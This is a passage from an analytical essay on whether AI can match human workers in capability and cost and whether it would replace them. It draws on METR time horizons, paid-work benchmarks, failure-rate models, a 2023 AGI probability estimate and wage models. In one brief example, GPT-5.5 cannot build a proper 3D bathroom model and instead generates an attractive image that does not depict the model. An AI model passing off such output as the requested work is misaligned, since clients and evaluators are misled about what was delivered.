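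If the trend continued, the time horizon would grow from 16 hours to a working year, about 2,000 hours, after seven more doublings. That would take about four years at seven months per doubling, or a little over two at four months, the pace METR thought possible for 2024. A horizon that long still would not establish the capability premise, because METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The tasks are also self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. METR found that AI systems did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of by automatic scoring.

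### Tests on work that people are paid for

Other researchers have built tests from a wider range of office and creative work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares three of these tests.

| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, mostly research and writing | 480 tasks from investment banking, consulting and corporate law | 240 freelance projects, mostly visual or multimedia |
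| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Who judges the result | Experts, against a professional's work | An AI model, against a list of required facts | Experts, against a professional's work |
| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro achieved the GDPval score. The score combines the 60% of tasks where experts preferred the model's work to a professional's and the 14% they called a tie. If GDPval's tasks were a fair sample of the economy's work, this would come close to establishing the capability premise for tasks. But OpenAI, which developed GDPval, chose only occupations with substantial digital work, and each task comes with the information needed to do it. In the same month, the best system produced acceptable work on only about one freelance project in 25.

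AI systems did worse on the APEX-Agents tasks than on those in GDPval, even though the APEX-Agents tasks are much shorter, so length does not explain these differences. One reason may be that the APEX-Agents tasks come with many irrelevant files, as real office work does. Another is that their creators deliberately made them hard for AI, so the 30% may understate how well AI can do ordinary work in these professions.

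The Remote Labor Index is the most realistic of the three because its projects are commissions that freelancers had completed for paying clients. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the projects come from 23 kinds of freelance work and represent over 6,000 hours of professional labour. One project is to redesign an engagement ring with a different cut of stone, and another is to produce a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company from a recorded voiceover. An AI system passes if human judges consider its work at least as good as the professional's.

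Scores on this test have risen fast. When the test came out, the best score was 2.5%, or six of 240 projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 passed on 15.8%, or about 38 projects, compared with 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, dates the rise to between October 2025 and July 2026, though he gives the latest figure as 16.1%.

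Better models probably account for much of the improvement, though some of it may come from better test conditions. In the earliest runs, the systems had one hour per project and little of the software they needed. The latest runs allowed up to 24 hours and added a second AI agent that criticised the work until it accepted the work or the budget ran out. But Brand and Burnham note that an earlier Claude model still scored only 4% after the testers had extended the time limit and installed more software. Fable 5 also did about twice as well as Opus 4.8 in broadly the same conditions, although it had a larger budget because it costs more to run.

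Even so, the best system failed on more than five in six projects. The Center for AI Safety shows three pieces of Fable 5's work, including the ring and the advertisement, and judges that a client would not accept any of them as finished. It also tried replacing the human judges with an AI judge, which ranked the systems in nearly the right order but passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects, almost three times as many as the human judges did. Scores from AI judges may therefore be useful for following a trend while greatly overstating how much work AI can do.

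The Remote Labor Index also casts doubt on using time horizons to predict progress across the whole economy. Time horizons rest on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI. This is roughly true in programming, but on these freelance projects the systems' success rate did not fall as human working time rose. The systems could take minutes to produce some digital art that would take a person hours, but they could not transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a skilled professional can do quickly. An AI system with a one-year time horizon in programming might therefore still fail at a task in another field that takes a person an afternoon.

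*Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) examined AI ability on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from the US Department of Labor's catalogue of occupations, using over 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers. It found that AI mostly improved gradually and across many tasks at once, with little evidence of sudden jumps in narrow sets of tasks. This supports the expectation that AI will keep spreading through written work. But the sample contained only tasks that a language model could attempt, so the study doesn't show what share of all work such tasks make up.

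### Computer screens and physical work

A lot of office work requires operating programs with a mouse and keyboard. AI systems can do this by taking a screenshot, clicking or typing, and taking another screenshot. In the Remote Labor Index, they worked this way on a computer with more than 30 professional applications for tasks such as 3D modelling, video editing and music. The Center for AI Safety considers computer use one of current AI agents' weakest skills. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to produce a picture of a redesigned bathroom from a 3D model. The 3D model it built was crude and misshapen, so it used an image generator to make an attractive picture that did not show the model.

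When METR extended its method to other fields, including computer use and self-driving, it found exponential growth there too, but from different starting points. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If a system had a ten-hour horizon in programming, a horizon a thousand times shorter in another field would be 36 seconds. Reaching ten hours from there would take about ten doublings, or roughly six years if that field also improved at a rate of one doubling every seven months. Uneven skills may therefore delay the required capabilities by years without making the capability premise false. But METR warns that its data for many of these fields are less robust, and nobody has shown that every field will keep pace.

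None of the paid-work tests requires an AI system to lift or move anything, so even a perfect score on all of them would not show whether general-purpose robots could do the work of a plumber, a nurse or a builder. Self-driving cars are the nearest case. A Persuasion essay sceptical about superintelligence mentions in passing that its author can tell a self-driving Tesla to go to the grocery store. Driving is demanding physical work, but the vehicle already existed, and roads have markings and rules. A plumber works in a different house every day, often with old pipes that nobody has documented, and a robot's mistake may flood the kitchen.

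Physical skills are also harder to improve through trial and error. A programming system can attempt the same task thousands of times in parallel, and a failed attempt does little harm. Practising on real pipes in parallel requires a separate robot for each attempt, and the robots can break things. Simulations can help where they match the real world closely enough. It is reasonable to expect AI to become capable of physical work later than digital work, but success in software is weak evidence about how much later.

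### What workers learn on the job

Long-serving employees know things that no set of instructions contains, such as which supplier is always late or why the company stopped using a certain kind of contract. METR says that its two-hour tasks represent what a new employee or outside contractor could do in two hours, and that someone already familiar with the project might need less time. Brand and Burnham similarly note that in the paid-work tests, the AI system receives one set of instructions and hands in one piece of work, with no chance to ask what the client wants or to learn from the client's reaction. They conclude that an AI system with high scores would be a better assistant but not a drop-in replacement for whole jobs.

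This objection is weaker for freelance work, where a human professional also often starts with little background. A company could also give an AI system its emails, contracts and accounts, which might leave it better informed than a new employee. But some of what experienced workers know was never written down, and the tests above do not measure whether an AI system improves over a year in one job. Anyone who thinks AI will soon be able to do whole jobs is therefore assuming either that it will learn from experience much as people do, or that most jobs need less of this learning than they seem to.

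### Pinker and Alexander on the limits of intelligence

The psychologist Steven Pinker objects more generally that every intelligent system is good at solving some problems but not others, and is "inherently limited by knowledge about the world attainable only by observation and experimentation." He makes this argument in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), in a passage that Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, quotes in his reply.

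Alexander answers the point about uneven abilities by arguing that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that if later models keep improving, they will eventually surpass people even at the things AI is relatively bad at. He cites research by Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto in which a single factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI systems' test scores, and he compares this to the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. He also mentions a spoof paper which argued that no machine could be "larger" than a person, because things can be large in one dimension and small in another, even though a cruise ship is larger than a person.

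The single factor isn't enough to support Alexander's argument. It shows that systems that do better on one test tend to do better on others, but they could all still be much better at some kinds of work than at others. Students who are good at physics are often good at French too, yet a whole class can be years ahead in physics. AI scores from the same month were as far apart as 74% on GDPval and 4% on the Remote Labor Index.

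Alexander's argument from continued improvement is stronger. He accepts that progress will level off at some point but sees no good reason to think this will happen just below human ability. In METR's data, an exponential curve fits the growth in time horizons much better than a straight line, and METR has seen no sign of a slowdown. But an S-shaped curve looks exponential at first, so early measurements can't show where it will flatten. This undermines confident claims either way about whether AI will stop short of human ability.

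Pinker is right that thinking alone can't supply every fact. A very intelligent system could not deduce a new drug's side effects without evidence from patients, and a five-year trial will still take about five years if an AI system designs it. This is a serious objection to stories in which AI makes decades of discoveries in a few weeks. It is a weaker objection to the capability premise, which concerns work that people can already do. Accountants rarely need new experiments, and most of what a trainee accountant has to learn is already written down. Pinker's limit does apply to ordinary jobs when the necessary knowledge is local, such as a customer's habits or the state of a boiler, but AI systems could in principle observe these things too.

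### Forecasts and their record

Forecasters disagree about when AI will match people at most work, and they often have different milestones in mind. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario that Alexander co-wrote, describes a superintelligent AI that later kills everyone. Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (November 2026) points out that 2027 was then only about six weeks away, and that it was the scenario authors' modal year, while their medians were somewhat later. The modal year is the single most likely year, though its probability may still be low. Someone who gave 2027 a 15% chance, each of the next three years 10%, and 2031 8% would have a modal year of 2027 but a median of 2031.

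The superforecasters whose answers Carlsmith reported in 2023 were far more cautious, giving AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070. The two groups may have defined their terms differently, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of about four decades.

Several past predictions about language models turned out to be too cautious. In *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* (2022), the computer scientist Aaronson recalls an exchange about whether larger versions of GPT-3 would be able to do all human intellectual work. Pinker and several others were more impressed by the model's blunders than by its abilities, and Aaronson and Scott Alexander took the opposite view. GPT-3 could fail to work out how many trophies are on a table after someone adds one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and GPT-4 could solve the problem. In 2023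 Pinker wrote that he doubted AI "will improve exponentially". He has since admitted that he underestimated how capable language models would become, according to *哈佛大学心理学家：渲染“AI 末日”无助于应对风险，应审慎开展安全工程*, a report on the Chinese technology news site IT之家.

This record should make people wary of arguing that AI will never do something because it can't do it now. It is weaker evidence about whole jobs, because Alexander selected the examples to criticise Pinker and they mostly concern short questions, where language models have improved most. The essay in Persuasion fairly points out that lawyers do not spend their days answering bar exam questions, so a forecaster could have been right about every exam and still wrong about when a law firm could do without lawyers.

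### Which version the evidence supports

The evidence for the capability premise is strongest for self-contained digital tasks. AI can already match professionals on many of these tasks when someone supplies clear instructions and the necessary materials and can check the result. If current trends continue, it will probably be able to do most of them before long. The evidence for whole remote jobs is weaker. AI still fails at most of the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Even success on separate projects would not show that AI could hold a job for years, but scores are rising so quickly that it would be unwise to rule this out.

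The five-step argument requires AI to do most economically valuable work, including physical work. This may turn out to be true, but it depends on progress in robotics and on-the-job learning, which the tests described here do not measure. Someone who assigns a high probability to the version about digital tasks should therefore assign a lower one to the full premise, and use that lower probability for the first step of the argument.

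## Whether AI will cost less than human labour

The price of a single attempt can understate the cost of using an AI system for a job it can do, because some attempts fail and someone has to check them all. A better test of the cost premise is to compare a person's pay with the cost of each AI result acceptable to a buyer.

### The cost of an accepted result

Let c be the compute cost of one attempt, v the cost of checking it, and p the probability that it succeeds. Let w be the hourly cost of employing a person and h the number of hours that person needs. AI is cheaper if

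(c + v) / p < w × h

The formula divides by p because a buyer needs 1/p attempts on average to get one success. This assumes that a failure doesn't change the next attempt's chance of success, and that checking catches every failure. It also assumes that the person gets the task right the first time.

The same AI system can cost less than a person for a short task and more for a longer one. Suppose a person costs $60 an hour, so a four-hour task costs $240. If each AI attempt costs $80, including checking, and half of the attempts succeed, AI costs $160 per accepted result. For an eight-hour task, a person costs $480. The cost of each AI attempt also doubles, to $160, but if only a quarter of the attempts succeed, AI costs $640 per accepted result.

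In both cases an AI attempt costs a third as much as hiring the person, so AI has to succeed more than a third of the time to be worth using. The same threshold applies if the buyer tries AI once and hires the person when it fails. Trying AI first costs an average of $200 for the four-hour task, compared with $240 for hiring the person from the start, and $520 for the eight-hour task, compared with $480.

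Cheaper compute reduces the cost of AI less when people have to check the results. Suppose that $120 of the $160 for an eight-hour attempt pays for two hours of a checker's time. Even if compute became free, AI would cost $480 per accepted result, the same as the person. If compute stayed at $40 but half of the attempts succeeded, AI would cost $320. AI should therefore undercut people sooner where checking is cheap. Programmers can often check code with automatic tests, for example, whereas a lawyer has to read a legal opinion.

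The buyer may also be able to split the work into two four-hour tasks, each checked separately. With AI, these would cost $320 in total, half as much as one eight-hour task. This works only if the task divides cleanly and the checker can spot a mistake in the first half before the second half builds on it.

In practice, attempts are not independent. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. If a system's chance of success depended only on how long the task takes a person, and repeated runs were otherwise independent, all of its runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases, but they did in 83%. A system that has failed at a task once is therefore likely to fail at it again.

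This can make retrying very expensive. Suppose half of a firm's eight-hour tasks suit the AI system, which succeeds at them 45% of the time but at the rest only 5% of the time. The average is still 25%. But the unsuitable tasks take 20 attempts each on average, so a firm that retried every task until it succeeded would spend about $1,780 per result instead of $640. A sensible firm would give up after a failure or two and hire a person. If it could tell the tasks apart in advance, it could save money by using AI only for the suitable ones, at about $356 each, even though AI is too expensive for the average task.

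Checkers also miss some failures. If they miss one in ten, about 9% of accepted four-hour results will be faulty, and about 23% of accepted eight-hour results. The harm from those faults should be counted as a cost of using AI. It may be trivial for a draft advertisement but far greater than anyone's wages for a bridge design. People make mistakes too, so a full comparison would also count the harm from faults in their work.

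### How success falls with task length

The drop from 50% to 25% in the example comes from a simple model that the philosopher Toby Ord proposed. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested that an AI system has a constant chance of failing in each minute that a person would need for the task. If T is the system's 50% time horizon, its chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

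p = 0.5^(t/T)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. In Ord's example, a system with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. The model fits a picture in which a long task is a series of steps that must all go right and AI systems rarely recover from mistakes.

People's success rates fell more slowly in METR's data. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half and more than 20% of those that took 12 hours, where a constant failure rate would predict about 6%. Ord thought people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes, but he also pointed out that the data combined people of different abilities, which could produce the same pattern.

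In February 2026 Ord gave up the constant rate for AI as well. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton, who had fitted a more flexible curve:

p = 0.5^((t/T)^k)

When k is 1, this is the constant-rate model. When k is below 1, the failure rate appears to fall as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k clustered around 0.6 for AI systems and were about 0.37 for people. The table applies both models to the earlier example, with T set to four hours and each attempt costing a third of the person's pay.

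| Task length | Person | AI, constant failure rate | AI, k = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $60 | $24 | $27 |
| 4 hours | $240 | $160 | $160 |
| 8 hours | $480 | $640 | $457 |
| 16 hours | $960 | $5,120 | $1,573 |

With k at 0.6, AI is slightly cheaper than the person for the eight-hour task. It becomes more expensive when tasks exceed a little over eight and a half hours, instead of a little over six. AI still costs more on much longer tasks, but the difference is far smaller.

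*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that such curves cannot show what happens during a task. Some tasks are harder than others of the same length. As tasks get longer, the hard ones drop out of the successes first, so the failure rate can appear to decline even if it is constant within every task. Ord had mentioned this possibility in his first essay. Zhao proves that the same curve can result from a failure rate that falls, stays level or rises within a task, and proposes distinguishing these cases by how often two runs of the same task both succeed. Applied to METR's earlier data, this method gives evidence against a falling rate for five leading models, but only under assumptions that cannot be tested with the data. In the later data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times.

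For a firm that tries AI once on each of many tasks, only the average success rate matters, but the reason for that rate matters if the firm retries failed tasks. If the curve mostly reflects differences between tasks, a task that AI has just failed is probably one of the hard ones. The $457 in the table is then too low, because it assumes that every new attempt has the same 35% chance of success.

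Costs are even less certain for work that must be right 99% of the time. Ord reports that the 99% horizon (the length of task that AI can complete with 99% success) is a twentieth as long on Hamilton's curve as on METR's own, although the two curves fit the data about equally well.

In all of these models, doubling an AI system's time horizon also doubles the length of the longest task on which it costs less than a person, as long as an attempt still costs the same share of the person's pay. If costs do stay in proportion, METR's trend would steadily extend the range of work for which the cost premise holds.

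### Falling prices and rising spending

In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord estimated what AI agents cost per hour of human work. He used a 2025 METR chart that shows how each system's time horizon grows with spending on a task, and divided the cost at each point by the number of hours a person would need. At their most economical, the systems ranged from 40 cents an hour, for xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to $40 an hour, for OpenAI's o3. The human software engineers in the comparison cost $120 an hour.

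The hourly cost rose steeply as systems approached the limit of their abilities. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, almost three times as much as an engineer. These figures are for attempts with a 50% chance of success, so the cost per success is twice as high. With GPT-5, each success cost about $20 on a 45-minute task, compared with $90 for an engineer, and $480 on a two-hour task, compared with $240 for an engineer. Checking the work would add to both GPT-5 figures.

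Ord found signs that systems with longer horizons also cost more per hour. If that continues, systems will be too expensive for many uses when they first become capable of longer tasks, so practical use will lag behind METR's trend. He warned that the chart covered few models and that the prices for OpenAI's models were estimates, which might be several times too high. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, an online discussion of his essays, he called the evidence weak and the trend noisy. A reader there objected that a task twice as long may be worth more than twice as much. If so, buyers might accept a higher hourly cost for longer tasks, at least where people could not deliver the same result as quickly.

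The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen fast. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of matching GPT-4 on a set of doctoral-level science questions had fallen about 40-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach et al., 2025) estimated a five- to tenfold fall a year across tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.

The price of existing AI tasks can fall while total spending rises, because firms also start using AI for harder tasks. Suppose a task that cost a firm $100 last year now costs $10, and the firm also starts using AI for a $200 task that no system could do last year. The price of the old task has fallen by 90%, but the firm's bill has more than doubled. Ord's figures help explain the rising spending at the frontier. Over seven years, models became about 4,000 times larger, and the number of times a model runs during a task grew about 100,000-fold.

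High costs at the frontier are therefore more likely to delay the point at which AI costs less than human labour than to prevent it. If AI costs ten times as much as a person for some task, a tenfold annual fall in price would close the gap in a year, and a fivefold fall would close it in about 17 months. These estimates assume that prices keep falling at those rates and that compute is most of the cost. Where people check the work, their wages are part of the cost and do not fall with the price of compute. The price trends also rely on test scores to compare models, and a cheap model that matches an older one on a test may be less reliable at real work.

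### Firms that spend more on AI than on pay

In 2026 several reports suggested that AI was already costing companies more than their staff. Landymore's *Bosses Are Blowing More Money on AI Agents Than It’d Cost Them* repeats the best-known example, in which Bryan Catanzaro, a vice president at the chip company Nvidia, told Axios that for his team "the cost of compute is far beyond the costs of the employees." Landymore also cites a software engineer in Stockholm who told the New York Times that he probably spent more than his salary on Claude, and a report in The Information that Uber's engineers had used up the company's AI budget for 2026. Some heavy users ran up bills of more than $150,000 a month.

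The examples compare total spending on AI with pay but leave out how much work the AI did, so they don't establish the headline's implication that these companies could have saved money by paying people to do the work instead. Suppose an engineer who earns $150,000 uses $200,000 of AI in a year, so the AI bill is larger than the salary. If the two together produce as much as three engineers, the company pays $350,000 for work that would otherwise cost $450,000. If they produce as much as one and a half engineers, it pays $350,000 for work that would otherwise cost $225,000.

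Catanzaro's team works on deep learning, so its compute bill may include training and testing models as well as using AI agents. The Uber example is about a budget, which a company can exceed while still spending far less on AI than on pay. Some of the spending is also probably wasted. Landymore describes engineers competing over how much AI they use, and says that Meta's performance reviews partly depend on it, which rewards employees for using more AI whether or not the results are useful.

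The reports are still evidence against the idea that AI labour will cost almost nothing. Engineers who can run several agents at once may use far more compute than their employers planned for, even if each request is cheap. But these companies were paying for both AI and engineers, so the reports are better evidence of what it costs to help people work than of what it costs to replace them.

### A 2023 case against cheap AI

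Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, made a much broader case that AI would not soon become cheap enough to do most human work. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker where Carlsmith worked. The contest defined AGI as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less." Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" and took it to require that such systems be in use at scale by 2043. A machine as intelligent as a person but too expensive for everyday work would not count. Their definition combines the capability premise and the cost premise with part of the replacement step.

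They interpreted "roughly human cost" as $25 an hour, including inference (running the trained system), a share of its training cost, and a robot body where the job needs one. 90% of the world's workers earned less than this. They deliberately set the limit high because they did not want the argument to depend on a technicality about cost, and because wages might rise by 2043.

They then listed ten steps and gave each a probability that assumed the earlier steps had happened.

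| Step by 2043 | Probability | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | Progress is promising, but nobody knows how to do it |
| AI learns jobs faster than people do | 40% | Many skills take people years of trial and error |
| Inference costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | Matching the brain's computation would cost far too much |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | Robots are improving but still struggle with basic tasks |
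| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | AI may need far more of both than industry can supply |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% | Frightened governments are likely to act |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% | Advanced AI might advise people to slow down |
| War does not derail progress | 70% | An invasion of Taiwan could halt most AI chip production |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% | The risk of engineered pandemics would rise |
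| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% | A severe one might cut off investment |

Multiplying the ten figures gives 0.4%. The first five, which concern technology and production, have a product of about 1.1%, and the other five, which concern possible disruptions, reduce that by a little over 60%.

The lowest figure, for inference costs, started from an estimate of how much computation the human brain performs. The researcher Ajeya Cotra had put it at about 10¹⁵ basic arithmetic operations a second, and Carlsmith had given a range of 10¹⁵ to 10²¹. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders favoured 10²⁰ to 10²¹. They multiplied the low estimates by about 1,000 because researchers had needed an artificial network of roughly 1,000 units to imitate one brain cell. They multiplied by another 100 because a cell can fire about 100 times a second and computes even when it does not fire.

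They assumed that an Nvidia H100 chip would perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second and cost $2.50 an hour. Matching the brain's computing power would then take between 100,000 and a million chips, costing $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour. They expected hardware to become only ten to 100 times cheaper by 2043. AI could therefore meet the $25 limit only if it needed perhaps a thousandth of the brain's computation or less, which they thought possible but unlikely. But on Cotra's estimate, a single chip would be enough, and it would already have cost $2.50 an hour in 2023. The cost step therefore depended heavily on how much computing power the brain has, and the available estimates of that differed by a factor of a million.

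Commenters criticised this part of the argument in particular. One pointed out that AI could already match people on many visual tasks with a tiny fraction of the computation that the essay attributed to the brain's visual system. By the essay's reckoning, GPT-3 should have been about as capable as a brain with 1,000 cells. The commenter also doubted that a useful AI would have to reproduce everything that happens inside a brain cell, since much of it may have nothing to do with computation.

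The commenter's other main objection was that the steps affect one another. Very efficient algorithms could make up for expensive chips, and an early breakthrough would leave more time for training. Multiplying the steps' probabilities as if they were independent would then make the outcome look far too unlikely. The commenter also thought slow learning was a weak obstacle, because thousands of copies of an AI system can practise at once and share what they learn.

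The authors replied that they did not think AI had to simulate brain cells or that GPT-3 was equivalent to 1,000 of them. They had used the brain only as a starting point and had allowed for AI that needed much less computation. They also stressed that their probabilities were conditional. In the essay, they had anticipated the charge of a multiple stage fallacy and admitted that multiplying ten probabilities almost always gives a low result. They argued that copies of an AI can learn by practising in parallel only where a simulation is good enough, and that self-driving cars had needed years on real roads. But they agreed that learning would not be an obstacle if AGI arrived early, and one of them was open to a higher figure.

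Conditional probabilities allow for correlation between the steps, but the reply doesn't show that every step is necessary. If AGI arrived early enough to learn at a human pace before 2043, it would not have to learn faster than people, so the 40% for that step would exclude some ways to succeed.

The inference step looks the most dated. Ord's figures for AI agents run from 40 cents to a few hundred dollars per hour of human work, far below $250,000. Those agents cannot do everything a person can, so the figures do not give the price of a system that could. But they suggest that programming, at least, needs far less computation than the brain-based estimate implied. The 60% estimate for algorithms also looks low after the progress of language models since 2023, though the essay's point that impressive demonstrations often precede years of unreliable performance is still relevant. There is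 less reason to revise the steps about robots and learning on the job.

If the probabilities for algorithms and inference costs both rise to 80%, the total becomes 2.7%. AI that needs less computation also needs fewer chips and less electricity, so the 46% for production should rise as well. Raising it to 80% brings the total to 4.6%, more than ten times the original answer but still low, in large part because of the deadline. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought that transformative AGI was rather likely by 2100, and the five-step argument sets no date, so their 0.4% is not the probability that AI will ever cost less than people.

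### Chips and electricity

If the capability premise is true, AI will succeed at most tasks, so firms should spend less on failed attempts and probably less on checking. Today's unreliable systems therefore make the cost premise look less likely than it would be if AI were capable. If capable AI remained too expensive, the main reason would be a shortage of chips or electricity.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected chips to improve more slowly than in the past. The amount of computation per dollar was growing by about 27% a year, but transistors were no longer getting cheaper, and the energy a transistor needs has a physical lower limit. If matching a human brain took as much computation as the top of their estimated range, electricity alone would cost about $100,000 an hour for each AI worker. A hundred million such workers would use power on the scale of all the sunlight reaching the Earth.

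These limits would be much looser if AI needed less computation. Under the same assumptions, an AI worker that ran on one H100 would use about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity, costing ten cents an hour. A hundred million of them would need 140 gigawatts, roughly the output of 140 large nuclear reactors. Building that much generating capacity would take years but would not require new physics.

Until the supply of chips catches up with demand, the price of AI labour will also depend on what else the chips could do. An owner whose chip can do a lawyer's work will not rent it out for a cleaner's wage. AI could then cost less than people in well-paid jobs but more than people in badly paid ones, even if it could do both kinds of work. This is why comparative advantage matters to the argument.

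## Whether capable and cheap AI would replace people

Even if the capability premise and the cost premise are both true, AI would not necessarily take over most economic activity. A firm that can buy the same work for less will usually do so, but wages can fall until people are worth hiring again, and when machines take over some tasks, the remaining ones can become more valuable. People might even keep well-paid jobs in an economy where AI does most of the work.

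### Substitutes, complements and bottlenecks

Two things are substitutes if a fall in the price of one reduces demand for the other, and complements if it increases that demand. Butter and margarine are substitutes, while printers and ink are complements. The same AI system can be a substitute for some workers and a complement to others. A program that translates contracts takes work from translators but may bring more work to lawyers with foreign clients.

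Suppose a house takes 1,000 hours of work, and machines take over 900 of them at almost no cost. The same builders can now finish ten times as many houses. They can't finish more than that, however fast the machines become, because the 100 hours of human work left in each house are a bottleneck. If buyers wanted ten times as many houses at the old price, the builders' pay could rise almost tenfold. If buyers wanted only twice as many, the work would take a fifth of the hours the builders used to work, and many of them would have to find other jobs.

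The economist William Baumol described a similar pattern across whole economies in 1967. Industries that become more productive quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy, while slower ones, including many services, expand. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2018) apply this to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* and suggest that growth may be limited by "what is essential and yet hard to improve." IESE Business School concludes that AI could therefore take over many jobs without reducing labour's share of income.

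In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Charles Jones, who co-wrote the chapter, argues that AI could well speed up economic growth, but that "weak links" will probably slow the acceleration. He points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times more productive.

Bottlenecks make the difference between "most" and "all" matter a lot. If machines could do 99% of the work on a house, the same builders could finish 100 times as many houses, but their labour would still limit the total. That limit would disappear if machines could do all the work, and there would be no reason to pay builders more than the machines cost. The Gradient's *Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve* makes the same distinction for economic growth, including growth from using AI in research.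 The capability premise covers only "most", so bottlenecks could remain even if it is true.

### From most tasks to all tasks

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how wages change as machines approach being able to do every task. It divides work into very small tasks that differ in how much computation a machine would need to do them. Machines can do the easier tasks, and over time they become able to do harder ones. The tasks are complements, so the economy needs all of them, but a machine and a person are perfect substitutes in any task that both can do.

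As machines become able to do more tasks, the existing machines have to cover a wider range of work, and people crowd into what is left. At first this raises pay, because the economy produces more and still depends on people for the remaining tasks. Eventually there are so many people for so few tasks that their labour is no longer scarce. If K is the amount of capital and L the amount of labour, in units that do equal amounts of work, this happens when the share of tasks machines can do reaches

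K / (K + L)

The threshold is 50% with equal amounts of capital and labour, and about 91% with ten times as much capital as labour. Beyond the threshold, an hour of human work earns only as much as a unit of capital.

The table applies the model's formulas to one of Korinek and Suh's examples, in which there is ten times as much capital as labour and the tasks are strong complements. Output and wages both start at 1.

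| Share of tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Workers' share of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 100% |
| 50% | 2.4 | 2.4 | almost 100% |
| 80% | 7.3 | 6.6 | 91% |
| 82% | 8.2 | 6.8 | 84% |
| 90% | 11.0 | 1.6 | 14% |
| 91% or more | 11.0 | 1.0 | 9% |

When machines do 80% of the tasks, they have arguably taken over most economic activity, yet workers earn more than six times their original wage and receive nine tenths of all income. The replacement step can therefore be true without mass unemployment or poverty. But once machines do 91% of the tasks, wages have fallen back to their original level. An economist could not have predicted this fall from wages over the first 80%, so decades of rising pay alongside automation are weak evidence about what happens when nearly all tasks are automated.

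The outcome also depends on how fast people build more capital. With 100 times as much capital as labour, the threshold rises to about 99%, so Korinek and Suh describe wages as the result of a race between automation and investment. Wages can rise forever if enough tasks always remain too hard for machines. In two of their scenarios, machines become able to do every task, within 20 years in one and within five in the other. Wages collapse in both, even though the economy grows up to ten times as fast as in their business-as-usual scenario. In another scenario, AI quickly takes over many tasks but leaves a long tail of hard ones, and wages collapse but recover once investment has caught up.

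These results depend on the assumed pace of automation, which the model does not predict. In the basic version, all workers are alike and can move freely to any remaining task. When Korinek and Suh let workers differ in skill, they found that a shrinking group of superstars might earn ever higher wages while most people's labour lost much of its value. The average wage could then remain high long after most workers had become worse off.

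### Pay tied to the price of compute

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI can do all economically valuable work given enough compute, and that the supply of compute keeps growing without limit. He divides work into bottleneck work, which must increase for the economy to keep growing, and supplementary work, which need not. Bottleneck work might include producing energy, delivering goods and doing science, while supplementary work might include hospitality, crafts and design.

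In his model, AI eventually takes part in all bottleneck work, because growth would stall if any of it depended only on a fixed number of people. People may still do some of that work alongside AI, and they may do parts of the supplementary work alone. In either case, an employer will not pay them more than the cost of the compute that could do the same job. If an hour of a designer's work would take $30 of compute, the designer can earn up to $30 an hour, however rich the rest of the economy becomes. Wages stay above zero because compute used for design is not available for anything else, but labour's share of total income tends towards zero.

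How soon this happens depends on how much computation it takes to replace a person. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers can perform about 10²¹. On those figures, the computers match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. Their total capacity would have to grow at least 80,000-fold to match eight billion people, and even then labour could receive half of all income. But the prices of today's AI agents suggest that AI might need far less computation than a brain for the same work, in which case labour's share of income could start to fall much earlier.

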